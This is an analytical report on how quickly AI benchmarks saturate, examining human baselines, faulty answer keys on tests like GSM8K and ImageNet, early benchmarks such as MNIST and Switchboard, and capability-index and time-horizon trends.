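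The 65% that leaderboards often show beside GPQA Diamond scores is the expert score on the full GPQA set. For Diamond, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists expert scores of 81.2% from GPQA's own specialists and 69.7% from specialists OpenAI recruited. Much of the gap probably comes from how GPQA's makers chose Diamond's 198 questions. They favoured questions that their specialists had answered correctly and most non-specialists had answered wrongly. This raises the specialists' score and lowers the non-specialists' score, which is 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The answers of OpenAI's specialists weren't used to choose the questions, so 69.7% is probably the fairer estimate of expert performance.

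### How far the date moves on MATH and GPQA

MATH came out in March 2021, when the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if trends continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%, the weakest student's score. Google's Minerva passed that score in June 2022 with 540 billion parameters. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced Minerva, which had extra training on scientific and mathematical text. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) reports its score as about 50%.

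OpenAI's o1, which scored 94.8% in September 2024, seems to have been the first general-purpose model to beat the medallist's 90% while giving only one answer per problem. Models therefore reached "human level" on MATH either 15 or 42 months after its release, depending on which student is the baseline.

The rules for how models may answer can also change the interval. Part of Minerva's score came from generating many answers and selecting among them. If only single answers count, Minerva may not qualify, and the first model past 40% may have been GPT-4, which scored 52.9% in Google's comparison. GPT-4 came out 24 months after MATH, so the difference between the two baselines would then shrink to 18 months. Specialised systems that choose the best of many answers may also have passed 90% somewhat before o1.

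On GPQA Diamond, the choice between the two expert scores matters much less.

| Source of model scores | First model above 69.7% | First model above 81.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tests | o1, after 13 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 16 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI's own results | o1, after 10 months | o3, after 13 months | 3 months |

In this case, the date depends as much on who tests the models as on which experts they are compared with. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 had beaten the specialists it had recruited, three months before the full model appeared in Epoch AI's data. Google's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86.4% in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is higher than Epoch AI's 84%, though both exceed the higher expert score.

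The choice between MATH's two human scores changes its time to saturation by more than two years, because the scores are 50 points apart and models took that long to cover the distance. The choice matters less for GPQA, where the two human scores are less than 12 points apart and model scores were rising quickly. A less demanding baseline would still have made a large difference on GPQA. Skilled non-specialists scored 34% on the full set, and GPT-4 already scored 39% when the benchmark came out, so GPQA would have counted as saturated at release.

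### Wrong reference answers

Errors in an answer key affect human scores as well as model scores. Declerck and colleagues cite a BoolQ question that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage says shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer is yes, so a careful reader is marked wrong. A model trained on thousands of similar items may learn patterns in the answer key and give the answer that is marked correct.

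Wrong reference answers also lower a test's ceiling, but estimates of ImageNet's error rate vary widely. The 2014 experiment found about five wrong labels among 1,500 images, or 0.3%, under rules that allowed five guesses per image. Northcutt and colleagues later estimated 5.8%. Most recently, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimated about 12% in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that a third of the images need more than one label.

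A label error rate of 12% would put ImageNet's ceiling at about 88%, but the best model had already scored 91% in 2021. Models may have passed that ceiling by learning the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. When Volkov and colleagues corrected the labels, models trained in the standard way on labelled images gained at most 1.2 points, while general models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6. The general models had probably been giving more answers that were correct but didn't match the old labels.

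Filtering a test for difficulty can increase its share of faulty questions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. If the test's makers keep only the questions the model was marked wrong on, 190 sound questions remain along with all 50 faulty ones. The key's error rate rises from 5% to 21%, and the score for answering every question correctly falls from 95% to 79%.

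Something like this seems to have happened to ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models find difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that about 36% of its labels are wrong, though part of that estimate depends on one volunteer's judgement of 200 images. Humanity's Last Exam may have a similar problem, because its organisers also rejected questions that leading models could answer. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* discusses FutureHouse's estimate that nearly a third of the reference answers in those subjects are likely wrong. On a health-related subset, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% when counting every answer that at least one reviewer disputed. If 18% to 25% of all the test's answers were wrong, its ceiling would be 75% to 82%, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 53% in June 2026, would have 22 to 29 points left to gain instead of 47.

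### The "42%" error rate for GSM8K

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* misreads a review when it says the review found "invalid question rates" from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K.

The review is by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that if a test measures one ability, models that answer one question correctly should tend to do better on the others, so a question that breaks this pattern is suspicious. For each of nine tests, they ranked the questions from most to least suspicious, and reviewers checked the top 50.

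The numbers on the paper's chart are counts of faulty questions among those 50. GSM8K's 42 is therefore 84% of the questions checked, which matches the highest rate in the paper. The AI Index's chart gives rates of 9%, 23% and 31% for three of the tests, but odd percentages are impossible in a group of 50 because each question is worth two percentage points.

| Test | Faulty questions among the 50 checked | Share of those 50 | Minimum share of the whole test |
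|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school maths | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MedQA | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
| ThaiExam | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |

The last column shows the number of faulty questions divided by the size of each test. These figures are minimums because the unchecked questions may contain more errors. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article about the research, correctly explains that the 84% refers to flagged questions, but presents it as the result across all nine tests, when their average was 33%.

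For GSM8K as a whole, Truong and colleagues cite an error rate of about 5% in one place and use a list of 88 faulty questions out of 997, or 8.8%, in another. Their reviewer found 16 more. The total also depends on what counts as a fault. In a separate check of the first 100 questions, about 30 were invalid, roughly 28 of them because of grading problems, such as software that rejected "$7.00" when the expected answer was "$7". Better grading software would fix these without changing the questions.

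Even a modest number of faults in a test can hide differences between the best models and make a strong one look weak. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier team corrected the test, and second from the top afterwards. Faults can also make leading models appear stuck below 100% when they have already reached the test's real ceiling.

### Whether to keep human baselines

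Human baselines make benchmark scores more meaningful to people who don't develop models. A gap of two standard errors between two models helps their developers, but most people would rather know whether either model does better than a specialist. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab argues this about scores that combine many benchmarks. A combined score of 2.54 is hard to interpret until you know that specialists in the relevant fields score about the same. A human score also stays fixed when a new model comes out, unlike a ceiling that researchers estimate from the best result so far.

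The Lab's human data are also weak, with only two to four scores for most groups of people. When the Lab included all its benchmarks, average people appeared more capable than specialists, because they had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans and hard for models, while the specialists had taken difficult science tests. The Lab therefore left eight of its 38 benchmarks out of the main analysis. It also took the students' scores on 20 problems from the whole MATH test and applied them to the test's hardest level.

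Human baselines help explain what a score means, but they are a poor way to date a benchmark's saturation. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because the scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models may still differ after passing them. On FrontierMath, for example, teams totalling about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists collectively solved 35% of the problems they attempted in four and a half hours. Claude Fable 5 later solved 87% of Tiers 1–3, so most of such a test's useful range can lie above the human score.

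### What different baselines do to the trend

The table compares the intervals for four benchmarks under a lower and a higher human score. For GLUE, the higher score replaces the crowd workers' grammar result with the linguistics students', which raises the average from 87.1 to about 87.6. For ImageNet, the lower score is the second annotator's. A system called Clarifai narrowly beat it in 2013 with an error rate of 11.7%, though the annotator had labelled too few images for such a small difference to mean much. The longer interval for ImageNet, about six years, is Meta AI's figure.

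| Benchmark | Released | Months to pass the lower score | Months to pass the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | About 48 | About 72 |
| GLUE | 2018 | Under 15 | Under 15 |
| MATH | 2021 | 15 | 42 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 13 | 16 |

All three newer tests lasted less time than ImageNet under every combination of these baselines. But the choice of baselines could create or erase a trend among the newer tests. The interval falls by 29 months from MATH to GPQA if the baselines are the medallist for MATH and OpenAI's specialists for GPQA. It rises by one month if they are the weakest MATH student and GPQA's own specialists.

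Human baselines became more demanding between GLUE, which used crowd workers, and GPQA, which used specialists. More demanding baselines make newer tests seem to last longer, so this change would hide some of the shortening that easier baselines would have exaggerated. MNIST may be an exception among the oldest tests, because its 18 years to saturation depend on a very low estimate of human error.

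The choice of human baseline explains even less of the more recent drop in time to saturation, from the 2018–2021 tests to those released since 2023. R0bk's list doesn't use a human threshold, and neither do the main saturation dates for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so a different human baseline would not change any of them.

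## Why early benchmarks stayed useful for a decade or more

The belief that benchmarks used to last much longer rests mainly on a few famous old tests, especially MNIST and ImageNet, which researchers used for well over a decade. But a benchmark can stay in use long after its scores have saturated, or stay unsolved for years because no system makes any progress on it. Either way, the test does not measure progress for the whole period.

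### MNIST and the last 50 digits

Scores on MNIST were close to the ceiling from the start. In 1995, *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, compared eleven methods on it. The best, a committee of three neural networks, misread 0.7% of the 10,000 test digits. The paper put the human error rate at about 0.2%, but didn't explain where that figure came from.

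LeCun, Cortes and Burges's public list of results, *The MNIST Database*, gives error rates for 1998 from 12.0% for the simplest method down to the same 0.7%. The best systems already misread only 50 more digits than the estimate for humans. The table shows the records on that list.

| Year | Lowest error | Digits misread | Score on the Dynabench scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.70% | 70 | −1.00 |
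| 2002 | 0.56% | 56 | −0.72 |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 40 | −0.40 |
| 2006 | 0.39% | 39 | −0.38 |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 35 | −0.30 |
| 2011 | 0.27% | 27 | −0.14 |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 23 | −0.06 |

The last column uses the Dynabench formula, which sets every test's starting score at −1 and the human score at 0. On that scale, MNIST's gap of half a percentage point looks as large as ImageNet's, which was 23 points at the first competition. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) uses a range from −100 to 0, so each extra digit that a system reads correctly raises MNIST's curve by two points. The first system on that curve made only 70 mistakes in 10,000, even though the curve looks like a long climb towards human ability.

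*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported the 2012 MNIST record and described it as the first result close to human performance. The record came about 14 years after MNIST's release, if the dataset is dated to 1998. But *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), which tries to reconstruct how MNIST was built, reports that the dataset was ready by the summer of 1994, which makes the interval about 18 years.

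The date of parity depends even more on the human estimate. If people misread 0.4% of the digits, machines caught up in 2003 rather than 2012. There was also little left to gain by 2012. Northcutt and colleagues found 15 mislabeled digits, so even a perfect reader would be marked wrong 15 times, only eight fewer than the 2012 record.

MNIST would have counted as saturated at release by current standards. Its best systems already scored far above 80%, the level at which Ofir Press considers a new test dead. Akhtar and colleagues' default saturation index, though lenient for large tests, would have been about 0.91 for the 1995 results.

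Researchers kept using MNIST for other purposes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says it was the main point of reference for over a decade but is now more of a sanity check, a quick way to confirm that a program works. MNIST can also still distinguish between some unusual systems. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) notes that experimental computing hardware often reaches only about 90% on it, which is worse than software from 1998.

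### ImageNet before and after 2012

ImageNet left much more room for improvement. The dataset appeared in 2009, and an annual competition based on it began in 2010. Systems had five guesses to identify the main object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The table combines figures from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* with 2015 and 2017 figures from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

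| Year | Winning error | Reduction since the previous row | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 11 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 4 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 6 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 24 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 36 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% | – |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 37% | – |

A dash marks a figure that doesn't apply or isn't cited here. The team counts include teams that entered only the competition's other tasks.

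The 2012 winner, later known as AlexNet, was that year's only entry to use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered such a system in 2010 or 2011, and nearly everyone did by 2014. The 2012 runner-up made errors on 26.2% of the images, slightly more than the previous year's winner.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, just below the 5.1% of the better of the two human annotators. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which won that year's competition, as the first to beat the human error rate, but the two results are less than a year apart.

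Models reached the human baseline on ImageNet about six years after its release and less than three years after the first deep-learning entry. The second interval is close to the 30-month median for the 2018–2021 tests on R0bk's list. Much of the difference between ImageNet and those later tests is the time it took for a working method to appear.

ImageNet stayed useful after models passed the human score. In 2014, the competition's organisers had described their datasets as "far from saturated" because difficulty varied so much between categories. When they took the best result from any entry for each category, it was 100% for 121 categories but only 59% for the hardest.

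The organisers retired the ImageNet classification contest in 2017, but models still had room to improve under a stricter rule that counts only a model's first guess. The 91% that Stanford HAI gives for 2021 uses this rule. Researchers also used ImageNet to choose between methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that they adopted several now-standard training techniques because these improved ImageNet scores. Most teams in the 2014 contest for locating objects in pictures also used the classification images as extra training data.

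By 2020, small gains on ImageNet had become hard to interpret. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that non-expert annotators, on average, couldn't tell the best models' answers from ImageNet's own labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels and found that gains on the old labels had become less closely tied to gains on the new ones. The link was still significant, so ImageNet still measured some progress. The benchmark lasted about six years by the human-baseline rule, but over a decade if the end point is the ceiling for single-guess accuracy.

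### Switchboard and the Winograd Schema Challenge

Switchboard is a better example of a test that lasted because it was hard. It consists of telephone conversations between strangers, who speak without a script, hesitate and correct themselves. The metric is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% for Microsoft's system on the standard Switchboard test recordings. Professional transcribers, given the same recordings as part of their ordinary work, had an error rate of 5.9%. The result came 24 years after Switchboard's release in 1992, but only 16 years after the 2000 evaluation that supplied the test recordings.

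Others disputed the result. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, though Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication". IBM's researchers also thought 5.9% was too high an estimate of human error. They had people transcribe the recordings again and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that machines had not yet reached parity.

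Errors in the reference transcripts were larger than the margin in dispute. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check the transcripts. Most of the corrections concerned contractions, because a script had changed every "I'm" to "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. Correcting the transcripts cut the error rate of IBM's record-setting system from 4.39% to 2.72%, and further changes to the scoring reduced it to 2.3%. Under the corrected rules, the two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, but they transcribed whole conversations, while IBM's system received recordings cut into short segments.

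Under the usual scoring, no published system had beaten Switchboard's old human baseline of a 4% error rate by 2022, when the record was 4.3%. The benchmark therefore lasted 30 years partly because its human score was doubtful and its answer key was faulty.

The Winograd Schema Challenge (2012) lasted for a different reason. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two. In "The ladder didn't fit in the shed because it was too long", the word "it" means the ladder. Changing "long" to "short" makes "it" mean the shed. Grammar alone doesn't determine which noun "it" refers to, so the test was meant to require common sense.

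R0bk counts 87 months from the test's release to saturation, which puts saturation around 2019. Progress seems to have stagnated for most of that time and then come suddenly. In May 2019, the best score on GLUE's version was still no better than a trivial guess, but it rose by 25 points within a few months. The test saturated around the same time as GLUE and SQuAD, though it had come out several years earlier.

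### Early tests that didn't last

These four benchmarks are famous partly because they lasted. The AT&T researchers behind MNIST had already used and given up on several other tests of handwritten digits.

The researchers' first dataset had 1,200 digits written by 12 people, usually split into 600 for training and 600 for testing. They abandoned it as "too easy" once systems passed 99% accuracy, although the best systems on MNIST started above 99%. With 600 test digits, a gap of half a percentage point between two systems would be just three digits.

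The next test used 2,007 digits from postcodes on American mail. Faulty cropping had spoiled about 2% of them, which became a problem when systems were soon making errors on only about 3%. The researchers also worried that about 60 mistakes were too few to judge systems by. In a third test, from the US standards agency NIST, census workers had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits, which were much messier. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups' digits to make MNIST.

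Speech recognition had a similar series of tests. According to Xiong and colleagues, researchers moved from small-vocabulary commands to newspaper articles read aloud, then to news broadcasts and finally to conversation. Machines matched people on carefully read newspaper speech before they did so on Switchboard's conversations, so looking only at Switchboard exaggerates how long speech tests lasted.

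Some early image tests were also saturated quickly. The system that nearly matched people on MNIST in 2012 also beat them on a 2011 traffic-sign test, with an error rate of 0.54%, about half the human rate. It saturated the traffic-sign test after about a year and nearly saturated MNIST after 14 or 18 years. GPT-4 did something similar to tests of different ages in 2023.

These short-lived benchmarks show that quick saturation is not new. Nobody has compiled a full list of early benchmarks with their lifespans, so it isn't possible to say how typical the short-lived ones were.

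### What slowed progress, and what has changed

Limited computing power was a major reason early benchmarks stayed useful for so long. In 1995, training the best MNIST system took 35 days on a workstation, so a researcher with one machine could try about ten such systems a year. By 2011, ordinary computers were over 60,000 times faster than in 1991, according to Cireşan and colleagues, and graphics processors trained neural networks at least 50 times faster than those computers did. Each of the 35 networks in their MNIST system trained in about 14 hours. By a rough calculation, training one at 1991 speeds would have taken more than 4,000 years.

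The 1995 comparison already included networks of the same general kind, so MNIST is good evidence that hardware held back ideas researchers already had. For ImageNet, the competition's organisers credit large amounts of training data as well as graphics processors. Both data and computing power have since become far more plentiful.

Researchers also had to train a separate system for each task. Cireşan and colleagues used similar networks for digits, traffic signs and Chinese characters, but adjusted the layers and retrained the networks for each. Microsoft's speech system combined several networks trained for telephone conversations. General pretrained models have since removed most of this work for text-based tests.

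A shortage of competitors probably mattered less. Only 21 teams entered ImageNet's first three competitions combined, and the largest single advance came in a year with just six teams. A better method produced that advance, and more teams entered afterwards. They may have helped keep progress fast, since the error rate fell by over 40% in 2014 and again in 2015.

The scarcity of alternative tests explains why early benchmarks stayed in use for so long better than it explains why progress on them was slow. Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks began to rise in 2013 and grew faster in 2017 and 2018. In 2020, researchers reported results on 432 language benchmarks and 1,100 vision benchmarks. Some of this growth may reflect better records of recent work. Still, a researcher comparing digit readers in 2000 had strong reason to use MNIST because other researchers had reported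 their results on it. Developers can now replace a saturated test much more easily, which shortens the time a test stays in use even if it saturates no sooner.

Greater difficulty could explain why Switchboard and the Winograd schemas stayed useful for so long, but it is a poor explanation for early benchmarks in general. Initial model scores on MNIST and ImageNet were closer to the human score than initial scores on most later benchmarks.

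The early image tests did have one advantage that many newer tests lack, which is that they are large enough to detect small improvements. When two systems read the same digits, Yadav and Bottou count the first as worse if

$$n_{12}-n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}$$

where $n_{12}$ is the number of digits that only the first system misreads, and $n_{21}$ is the number that only the second misreads. If a new system fixes four of the old one's mistakes and makes no new ones, the difference of 4 exceeds the required 3.4. If it fixes ten and makes six new ones, the difference is again 4, but the requirement rises to 6.8 and the gain could be luck.

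Model rankings on early benchmarks held up surprisingly well after years of test set reuse. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that the dataset's creators had never released. One standard network's error rate rose from 0.82% on the old digits to 1.08% on the new ones, but the ranking of different systems stayed broadly the same. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes a similar result for ImageNet, where models scored lower on newly collected images but newer models generally stayed ahead of older ones.

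In the 2014 ImageNet competition, the winner's lead of 0.66 percentage points was statistically significant by a very strict standard. With the same scores on a 500-question test, chance could produce a gap of about three points. Many of the best-known recent tests are that small or smaller, because expert questions and realistic software tasks are expensive to make. The MNIST record improved by half a percentage point over 14 years, a difference equal to one question on GPQA Diamond.

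## Whether the shortening remains on a common difficulty scale

Benchmarks may saturate sooner because models are improving faster or because new benchmarks leave less room for improvement at release. Separating these effects requires measuring test difficulty and models' yearly gains in ability in the same unit. Percentage points are unsuitable because a ten-point gain on an easy test may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a hard one.

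### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated such a unit from ordinary benchmark results. The paper was a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far below that level all score close to zero, and models far above it all score close to 100%.

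The slope, $\alpha_b$, determines how quickly scores rise in between. It is steep when a test's questions have a narrow spread of difficulty.

Ho and colleagues estimated model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

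The units are arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks with a slope of 0.08.

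### From two scores to an interval

The logit of a score $p$ is the logarithm of its odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. Because the logit reverses the S-curve, applying it to both sides of the score formula gives $\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$. Subtracting this equation at release from the same equation at saturation removes the difficulty, which the starting score already reflects. What remains is the capability that models have to gain. Dividing it by $g$, the capability they gain each year, gives the release-to-saturation interval:

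$$T = \frac{\text{logit}(s_{\text{end}}) - \text{logit}(s_{\text{start}})}{\alpha_b \, g}$$

This is the earlier $h/g$ with headroom in measurable units. It leaves out any wait before developers try the test.

The table uses an illustrative slope of 0.22, close to ARC-AGI's, and counts a test as saturated at 90%. The two rates are Epoch AI's estimates for models without and with extended reasoning.

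| Starting score | ECI points needed | Years at 6 points a year | Years at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

A test on which models initially score 10% takes 3.3 years to saturate if they gain 6 points a year on the common difficulty scale. Doubling that rate to 12 points would cut the time to 1.7 years, but so would a starting score of 50% at the original rate. The drop from 3.3 to 1.7 years is therefore not enough to tell whether models improved faster or started with a higher score.

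A test's slope matters just as much. At 14 points a year, scores would take 3.9 years to rise from 10% to 90% on a test with WeirdML's slope, but only 1.5 years on one with ARC-AGI's.

The formula is imprecise when starting scores are very low. Starting at 0.2% instead of 2% adds about ten points of headroom, or nine months at the faster rate, so FrontierMath's starting score of "under 2%" leaves its headroom uncertain. The formula also works better when scores are adjusted for guessing, which lowers GPQA's starting score from 42% to 23%.

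FrontierMath provides a rough check on the S-curve. In Epoch AI's data, a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an ECI of 133.6 scored 2% on the original tiers, and GPT-5 scored 25%. Those two results imply a slope of about 0.17. With that slope, Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 162.5, would have scored about 74%, but it scored 87%. The June 2026 corrections to the answer key probably explain part of the difference, so the curve was reasonably accurate over a range where scores more than tripled.

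### How fast models have improved

Epoch AI estimated the two rates by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models of each kind, using data from 1 September 2026. The line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and rises 14 points a year. It also starts almost five points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

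A simple regression on the published scores gives 90% ranges of roughly 4 to 9 points a year for the older trend and 13 to 15 for the newer one. These ranges are somewhat too narrow because the regression treats each model's score as exact, while GPT-4's score, for example, has a 90% interval of 121 to 130.

The older trend averages a slow year and a fast one. Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4, scored only 0.3 points higher. Over the next twelve months, the top score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. Progress may therefore have sped up in early 2024, about half a year before the first reasoning model.

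Ho and colleagues date the acceleration to April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year. One unit is about 24 ECI points, so growth rose from roughly 8 to 16 points a year. Their method for detecting such changes isn't very reliable. On simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time.

The acceleration doesn't extend to every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of faster progress on three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as earlier ones, but several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which was based on WeirdML. That may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts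 and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have recently trained for, or because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. A benchmark in a field without such checks could well take longer to saturate than the 14-point rate implies.

The rate for the whole field also hides differences between companies. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, possibly when it adopted large-scale training in reasoning, and whichever company was ahead set the record. The faster rate would then be weaker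 evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI reports that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. If the first and last scores in either series moved by one point in opposite directions, the estimated rate would change by about one point a year, which is much less than the gap between 6 and 14.

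The new method has a weakness in how it handles perfect scores, as Tim H found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). The S-curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI treats perfect scores as 99.9%. With a slope of 0.22, going from 99% to 99.9% adds about ten ECI points, so the choice of cutoff can affect the ECI scores of models that get everything right on an old test.

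Under the new method, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Extending the reasoning trend to Fable 5.2's release in November gives an expected score of 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the range expected from a steady gain of 14 points a year. This is only one model, but its score shows no sign of a slowdown.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure of progress doesn't depend on the ECI's benchmarks. METR gives AI agents mostly software tasks and compares their results with how long the tasks take human experts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

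In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since the record began in 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

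When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, METR's trend since 2023 converts to 14 ECI points a year, and its November figure converts to 17. The record ECI score rose by about 10.5 points a year from GPT-4 to the end of 2025, and by 14 a year in the reasoning era. METR's figures are somewhat higher, but both measures show faster growth than before.

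The agreement is less impressive because the two measures are related. Epoch AI got the exchange rate by comparing them, and both give a lot of weight to programming.

Equal doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth before 2025 may come from models crossing this easy stretch, but the best models had passed it by March 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then.

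Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend could be wrong.

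METR has its own difficulty with saturation. In January, it said that its tasks included relatively few that the newest models couldn't do.

### How much of the shortening comes from speed

The ECI can measure how much models improved between each recent test's release and its saturation. The table compares the highest-scoring model available at each point, using Epoch AI's September data.

| Benchmark | Months | Best ECI at release | Best ECI at saturation | Points gained | Points a year |
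|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 27 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 26 | 17 |
| FrontierMath (borderline) | 19 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 26 | 16 |

Saturating each of the three tests took almost the same gain in capability, so differences in headroom don't explain why GPQA lasted longest. GPQA came out when progress was slow. The record capability score rose by less than four points in GPQA's first ten months, before o1-mini, and by 23 in the following fourteen.

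The index is most useful for estimating how much faster progress shortened the lives of these tests. At the older rate of 6 points a year, a gain of 26 or 27 points would have taken about four and a half years. Faster progress since 2024 cut that time by more than half.

Tests from 2018 to 2021 are harder to compare because the index has no scores for the best systems of those years. A rough estimate is still possible for MATH, because the interval formula uses only a test's scores and slope. The best MATH score rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 94.8% in September 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the slope is about 0.15 for GSM8K and 0.26 for OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. If MATH's slope lies between the two, models gained 21 to 37 points on the index in 42 months, or about 6 to 10 points a year.

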